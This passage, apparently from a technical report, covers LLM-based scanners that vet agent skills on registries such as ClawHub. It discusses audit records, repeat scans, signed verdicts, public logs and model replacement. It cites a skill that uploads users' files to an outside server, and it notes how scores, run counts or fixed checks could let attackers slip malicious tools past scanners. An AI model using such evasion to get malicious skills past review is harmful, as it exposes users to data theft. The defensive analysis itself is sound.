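Koc and colleagues, who work at OpenClaw and NVIDIA, therefore reject allow-or-block decisions by a single scanner and treat SkillSpector's findings as advice to weigh with other evidence. Cisco also calls human review essential, despite its build option. Advisory findings don't block honest publishers, but they protect users only if someone acts on them. Koc and colleagues cite research showing that software engineers routinely ignore or suppress warnings. A label applied as widely as ClawHub's "suspicious", which covers more than a third of the catalog, makes this more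 likely. In 19 of the skill-vetter misses that Yang and colleagues examined, the agent advised the user to fix a dangerous part first but did not reject the skill.

A stricter position is to block only on evidence that someone can check without trusting the model, such as a known malware file or a recorded connection to an outside server. Evidence from running a skill seems to help. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), a language model that saw only the skills' contents had an F1 of 0.70 and 21 false positives. Adding records of what the skills did when run raised F1 to 0.85, and adding the results of fixed rules as well raised it to 0.89, with five false positives. A model still made the final decision, so these results support giving the model better evidence more than removing it. Digital signatures are also easy to check, and NVIDIA signs every file in its verified skills, but a signature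 shows who published the files and that nobody has changed them, not that they are harmless.

VirusTotal's recall suggests that requiring such evidence for every block would let most attacks through. The requirement makes more sense for lasting penalties than for a temporary hold. A registry could keep a tool unlisted for a day if three scans flag it, but require checkable evidence before permanently removing the tool or suspending its publisher. For the CSV skill, once the model has pointed to the evidence, a reviewer can easily check it by opening SKILL.md and reading the line that sends the user's file to an outside address.

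## Reproducing a verdict and keeping an audit record

Suppose a publisher disputes a block six months after the scan, and the registry wants to reproduce the verdict. It could try to replay the scan exactly, rerun it several times to see whether the scanner still blocks the tool about as often as before, or explain the old verdict from stored evidence.

To replay a scan exactly, the registry needs the same input, model weights, settings, software and hardware, as well as batch-invariant serving or an equivalent. If the scanner is an agent, the registry also needs a saved copy of every file, web page and database entry the agent read. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that hosted models do not guarantee identical output even at temperature zero.

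Anyone with the saved findings can recompute the verdict from the decision rule on any setup, without calling a model. The registry can do this to find a bug in its scoring program, or to work out which past verdicts a different threshold would have changed.

Repeating a scan requires the same model snapshot, prompt and settings, but not a deterministic server. The registry also needs enough runs from both dates, because a single run gives it almost nothing to compare. If the scanner blocked a tool in nine of ten runs in spring and in five of ten today, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 14% of the time. With 27 of 30 runs in spring and 15 of 30 today, that probability falls to about 0.15%.

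A reviewer can explain a verdict from stored evidence without using a model. A model's stated reasons may not be what led it to its answer, so the reviewer should check the evidence it cites instead. A program can do part of this by comparing quotations with the code. Zha and colleagues prompted a model to quote code for each operation it identified as relevant to security. Of 2,792 quotations, 2,418 matched the code word for word and another 200 matched after normalization. Zha and colleagues checked 38 of the others by hand and found that 35 referred to real code and three to unrelated functions.

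| Aim | Own server, everything saved | Hosted model, snapshot available | Hosted model, snapshot retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the scan exactly | yes, in a deterministic mode | only if the provider supports it | no |
| Repeat it and compare block rates | yes | yes, if nothing else has changed | no |
| Explain it from stored evidence | yes | yes | yes |

### What to record

| Field | Question it helps to answer |
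|---|---|
| Content hash | Which exact files did the publisher submit? |
| Exact text sent to the model | Did the model receive all of them? |
| Scanner and rule versions | Could a software update explain a new verdict? |
| Prompt version and hash | What did the scanner ask the model to look for? |
| Provider and model snapshot | Which model answered, and can anyone still run it? |
| Sampling settings | How much random variation should a reviewer expect? |
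| Raw output of every run, including failed ones | Did the runs agree, and what evidence did the model cite? |
| Decision rule and threshold | How did the findings become a verdict? |
| Time of each run | Did the verdict follow a known change? |
| Earlier verdicts | Has the verdict on these files changed before? |
| Human overrides, with reasons | Did a person change the verdict, and why? |

The content hash can mislead if the record omits the text sent to the model. When skill-scanner leaves an oversized file out of its prompt, a reader who sees only the hash may assume that the model reviewed the whole skill. Prompt version numbers can also mislead, because someone may edit a prompt and forget to change its number. Recording a hash of the prompt avoids this problem.

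Storage space is a weak reason to keep a smaller record. Even skill-vetter, which used about 95,000 tokens per skill with Qwen3.6, would produce around 0.4 MB of text per scan. Scanning every skill in ClawHub's May snapshot once would produce about 26 GB.

The record below is invented. It concerns the CSV skill from earlier, which a registry blocked in March and passed in September.

| Field | First scan | Second scan |
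|---|---|---|
| Date | March 3, 2026 | September 14, 2026 |
| Content hash | 7c1e…a9 | 7c1e…a9 |
| Text sent | all of SKILL.md | all of SKILL.md |
| Scanner, rules, prompt | 3.1, r14, p7 | 3.1, r14, p7 |
| Model | model-x, January 15 snapshot | model-x, August 20 snapshot |
| Temperature | 0 | 0 |
| Highest severity in each of five runs | HIGH, HIGH, MEDIUM, HIGH, HIGH | MEDIUM, MEDIUM, HIGH, MEDIUM, MEDIUM |
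| Evidence cited in every run | SKILL.md, line 31 | SKILL.md, line 31 |
| Decision rule | block if at least three runs report HIGH | same |
| Verdict | block | pass |
| Human override | none | September 16: block restored; line 31 uploads the user's file |

The matching hashes show that the publisher did not edit the skill. The scanner, rules and prompt are also the same, so the new model probably explains the difference. Chance could also explain it, because an unchanged scanner would produce a gap as large as four of five runs against one of five about 21% of the time. With ten runs per scan and the same proportions, that figure would be about 2%. If the provider has retired the January snapshot, the registry can no longer add runs to the first scan.

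Both models' verdicts cited line 31 and differed only on its severity, so the reviewer could still settle the case by reading that line. If the registry had kept only the latest verdict, the record would have shown a pass, and nobody would have had a reason to check it.

### What scanners and registries record today

Zha and colleagues built SCAN-MCP, which searches MCP servers for security flaws. It logs the provider, model identifier and prompt version for each model call. It also logs the model's rationale and confidence for its main reasoning steps, but uses them only for auditing. When the model proposes which function implements a tool, for instance, SCAN-MCP accepts the answer only if it passes three fixed checks against the source code.

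To confirm a finding, an analyst runs the attack in an isolated virtual machine and looks for the predicted effect, such as a new file. Another analyst could repeat this test years after the scanner's model has been retired. Zha and colleagues confirmed 124 of 150 findings (83%) this way, but they tested fewer than 1% of the 27,123 findings that SCAN-MCP reported.

The automatic filters also remove real flaws. Without them, analysts confirmed 44 additional flaws, but the share of findings they could confirm fell from 83% to 32%. With the filters on, SCAN-MCP found only about three-quarters of the flaws it found without them. SCAN-MCP also assumes the server's author is honest. A malicious author could write code to get around the fixed checks, so a registry cannot expect the same results on hostile submissions.

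Koc and colleagues recommend that future versions of the ClawHub dataset preserve each skill's revision, the scanner versions, the time of each run, and the model or policy version. They warn that outsiders may be unable to reproduce every scanner decision exactly from the redacted files alone.

ClawHub's public pages show some of these fields. *Omni-Agent Builder (OpenClaw)* (2026) lists the skill's version, the verdict, the model's name and confidence, the time to the minute, and reasons under five headings, but no content hash, prompt version or decision rule. *OpenClaw Guide*, which uses a newer format, lists findings but no model name or scan date. ClawHub may well store more than it displays.

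ClawHub's *Openclaw Signet*, an undated page about a tool that checks installed skills for tampering, rates the tool benign with high confidence. ClawHub's *Openclaw Signet* (2026) gives version 1.0.2 the status "Review" on May 1. As with Skill Review, a version number is missing, here from the undated page, but a hash on each page would show whether the scanned files were the same.

OpenClaw's open-source reviewing program, ClawScan, saves each scanner's raw output, which helps researchers reproduce ClawHub's results. However, it runs by default in a software image labeled "latest", and its local installation instructions for SkillSpector use NVIDIA's current code. The same command may therefore run different software next month. Researchers who want repeatable results should record the exact image and code revision.

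### Signed verdicts

A digital signature lets people outside the registry check that nobody has altered its records. in-toto, an open framework for verifiable claims about software, provides a standard format for statements that identify their subject by hash and make structured claims about it. SLSA, a specification for software supply-chain security, uses this format for verification summaries, in which a verifier certifies that it has checked some software against a policy. SLSA version 1.2 has fields for most of the audit record.

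| Part of the record | Field in a SLSA verification summary |
|---|---|
| Content hash | `subject`, with a digest |
| Registry, scanner version, model snapshot | `verifier`, with an optional list of component versions |
| Prompt, decision rule and threshold | `policy`, with an address and preferably a hash |
| Time | `timeVerified` (optional) |
| Detailed results | `inputAttestations`, with a hash of each separate statement |
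| Verdict | `verificationResult`, either PASSED or FAILED |

Companies already use the format for checks other than SLSA's security levels. Gradle's *Verification Summary Predicate* certifies that software went through a policy scan. Oracle's *Verification Summary Attestations* includes the full policy and the checking tool's version, and leaves the list of SLSA levels empty.

A language-model verdict is harder to record in SLSA's format. ClawHub's "Review" is neither PASSED nor FAILED, so the registry would have to add a field or a custom label for it. SLSA requires programs to ignore fields they do not recognize, so an ordinary installer would read PASSED and ignore an added field noting that two of five runs had flagged the tool.

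The detailed results need a separate statement. According to the security company Xygeni, in-toto's existing format for vulnerability reports covers the scanner, how and when it ran, the databases it used, and the findings with their severities. A registry could sign one such report per run and list the reports' hashes in the summary. To record the prompt and sampling settings, it could add extra fields or propose a new format to in-toto's maintainers.

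Everyone also has to compute a record's hash in the same way, because two programs can write the same record with its fields in a different order and get different hashes. At an IETF (2026) hackathon, seven groups working on signed records each had to solve this problem, and one learned "the hard way" to hash an identifier's bytes instead of its hexadecimal spelling. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* describes a system that puts AI agents' descriptions into a standard form before hashing them. A registry should standardize its records in this way but hash the tools themselves unchanged, because a tool's formatting is part of what the model reads.

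A signature proves who issued a verdict and for which files, but not that the verdict is right. According to SLSA, a summary also gives no protection if an attacker or a malicious insider controls the verifier. Koc and colleagues describe signing on ClawHub as proposed but not yet implemented, so these problems have not yet arisen there.

### What a public log adds

A registry that signs its verdicts can still delete an embarrassing one or sign a replacement with an earlier date. An append-only public log makes this much harder. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, an IETF standards document, describes a separate service that checks that a signed statement meets its policy, adds it to a permanent history, and returns a receipt. Microsoft says that nobody can delete or alter entries in its version and that outsiders can audit the log.

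With such a log, researchers could count how often a registry's verdict on the same content hash had changed. The log would also give users some protection against outdated verdicts. Suppose a registry passes a tool in March and blocks the same files in September. The publisher still has the March statement with a valid signature. None of SLSA's required checks concerns the age of a verdict, but an installer could look in the log for the newest verdict on those files.

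However, the log contains only what the registry adds to it. A registry could scan a tool five times and log only the verdict it prefers. If it logged each submission's hash and the planned number of runs before the first scan, missing results would be easier to detect.

The registry can log only the hash of a report and release the full report later. Readers can then check that nobody has changed it. A standard published in July 2026 lets an issuer sign only the hash of a document, and the IETF slides mention scan results as an example. If a report is very short, the registry should add a random string to it before hashing. Otherwise, someone could hash every likely report and see which one matches.

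### Changing the model

A registry that plans to replace its model should start with a fixed set of labeled tools from several sources, because a new model may fail mainly on one kind of attack. The set must be fairly large. If it contains 200 malicious tools, and the new model misses 16 that the old one caught but catches 6 that the old one missed, recall falls by five percentage points. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much by chance about 5% of the time. OpenClaw's maintainers keep a dated file of benchmark results and compare each proposed change with the latest one. A registry should also keep part of its test set private so that attackers cannot practice on it.

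Next, the registry runs both models on this set and on new submissions, but only the old model's verdicts take effect. It runs each model several times to separate drift from run-to-run variation. It should keep the prompt, rules and scanner version unchanged during the comparison, and finish before the provider retires the old snapshot.

People then review the tools on which the models disagree. These are enough to show which model is more accurate, because where the verdicts match, both models are right or both are wrong. If the verdict changes for 14% of 1,000 submissions, roughly the rate when GPT-5.4 replaced Qwen3.6 in skill-vetter, reviewers have 140 tools to read. They should start with tools that would go from block to pass, since each could expose users to an attack. They should also read a sample of the tools that both models pass, because the better model may still miss too many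 attacks.

The registry can now choose a new threshold, using half of the labeled tools to set it and the other half to check it. If no threshold gives acceptable results, the registry has to change the prompt or keep looking for another model.

Finally, the registry rescans the tools it already lists. At the prices Yang and colleagues paid, one scan of all 67,453 skills in ClawHub's May snapshot would cost between $27 and $37,000, depending on the scanner and model. Wrong blocks may do more harm than the expense. If the new model wrongly blocked 2% of the 41,743 skills that ClawHub rated clean, about 835 skills would lose their listings at once. The registry could begin with the most widely installed tools and have a reviewer check all but the most serious new blocks before they take effect. It should add each new verdict to the record with its date and model, and keep the old one.

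Daily scans of a small, fixed set of tools can reveal an unannounced update by the provider. Tools that got the same verdict in, say, 20 earlier runs are suitable, because several of their verdicts are unlikely to change on the same day by chance.

### How much to disclose

To fix a tool, its publisher needs to know what the scanner found, in which file and line, and why it matters. Such reports can improve software. Zha and colleagues reported a flaw in a widely used browser-automation server. The maintainers first considered it out of scope, but the same unsafe behavior was later patched.

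Scores and run counts are the details that help an attacker most, and an honest publisher can do without them. A blocked publisher who learns that only three of five runs flagged a tool knows that another submission has a good chance of passing. One who learns that the tool scored 52, when blocking starts at 51, knows that a small edit may be enough. A registry can therefore give publishers the evidence but show scores and run counts only to the people who handle appeals.

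This protects little at a registry like ClawHub, whose scanner anyone can run. OpenClaw says its first reviewing agent was closed-source, and that the problem is too new and changes too quickly for any one registry to handle alone. Researchers who find a malicious skill on ClawHub still report the specifics confidentially and publish only the proposed change to the scanner's configuration. An attacker may be able to infer from that change what the current scanner misses.

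According to OpenClaw, ClawHub also leaves low-confidence findings out of its public audit pages to keep the pages focused on useful evidence. This makes them easier to read but hides signs that another scan might have reached a different verdict.

Researchers who study stability need a history of verdicts on unchanged files. A registry can publish its flip rate, the daily share of blocked tools, and the number of verdicts that changed with each new model. These figures give an attacker little help with a particular tool. Full records are more sensitive because they contain working attacks and sometimes passwords that publishers left in their files. Koc and colleagues removed 387 values that looked like secrets before releasing the ClawHub data. Redaction changes the files and their hashes, so an outside rescan tests a slightly different input. Registries could publish the original hash beside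 the redacted text and give vetted researchers access to the full records.

Users also deserve to know when a scanner fails. OpenClaw does not publicly disclose vulnerabilities in the ClawHub service by default, but it makes an exception if malicious content reaches users because of a platform failure. A fault that caused the scanner to pass tools without reading them would probably qualify. If the registry had saved the exact text sent in each scan, it could find every tool that passed this way, rescan those tools and warn the people who installed them.
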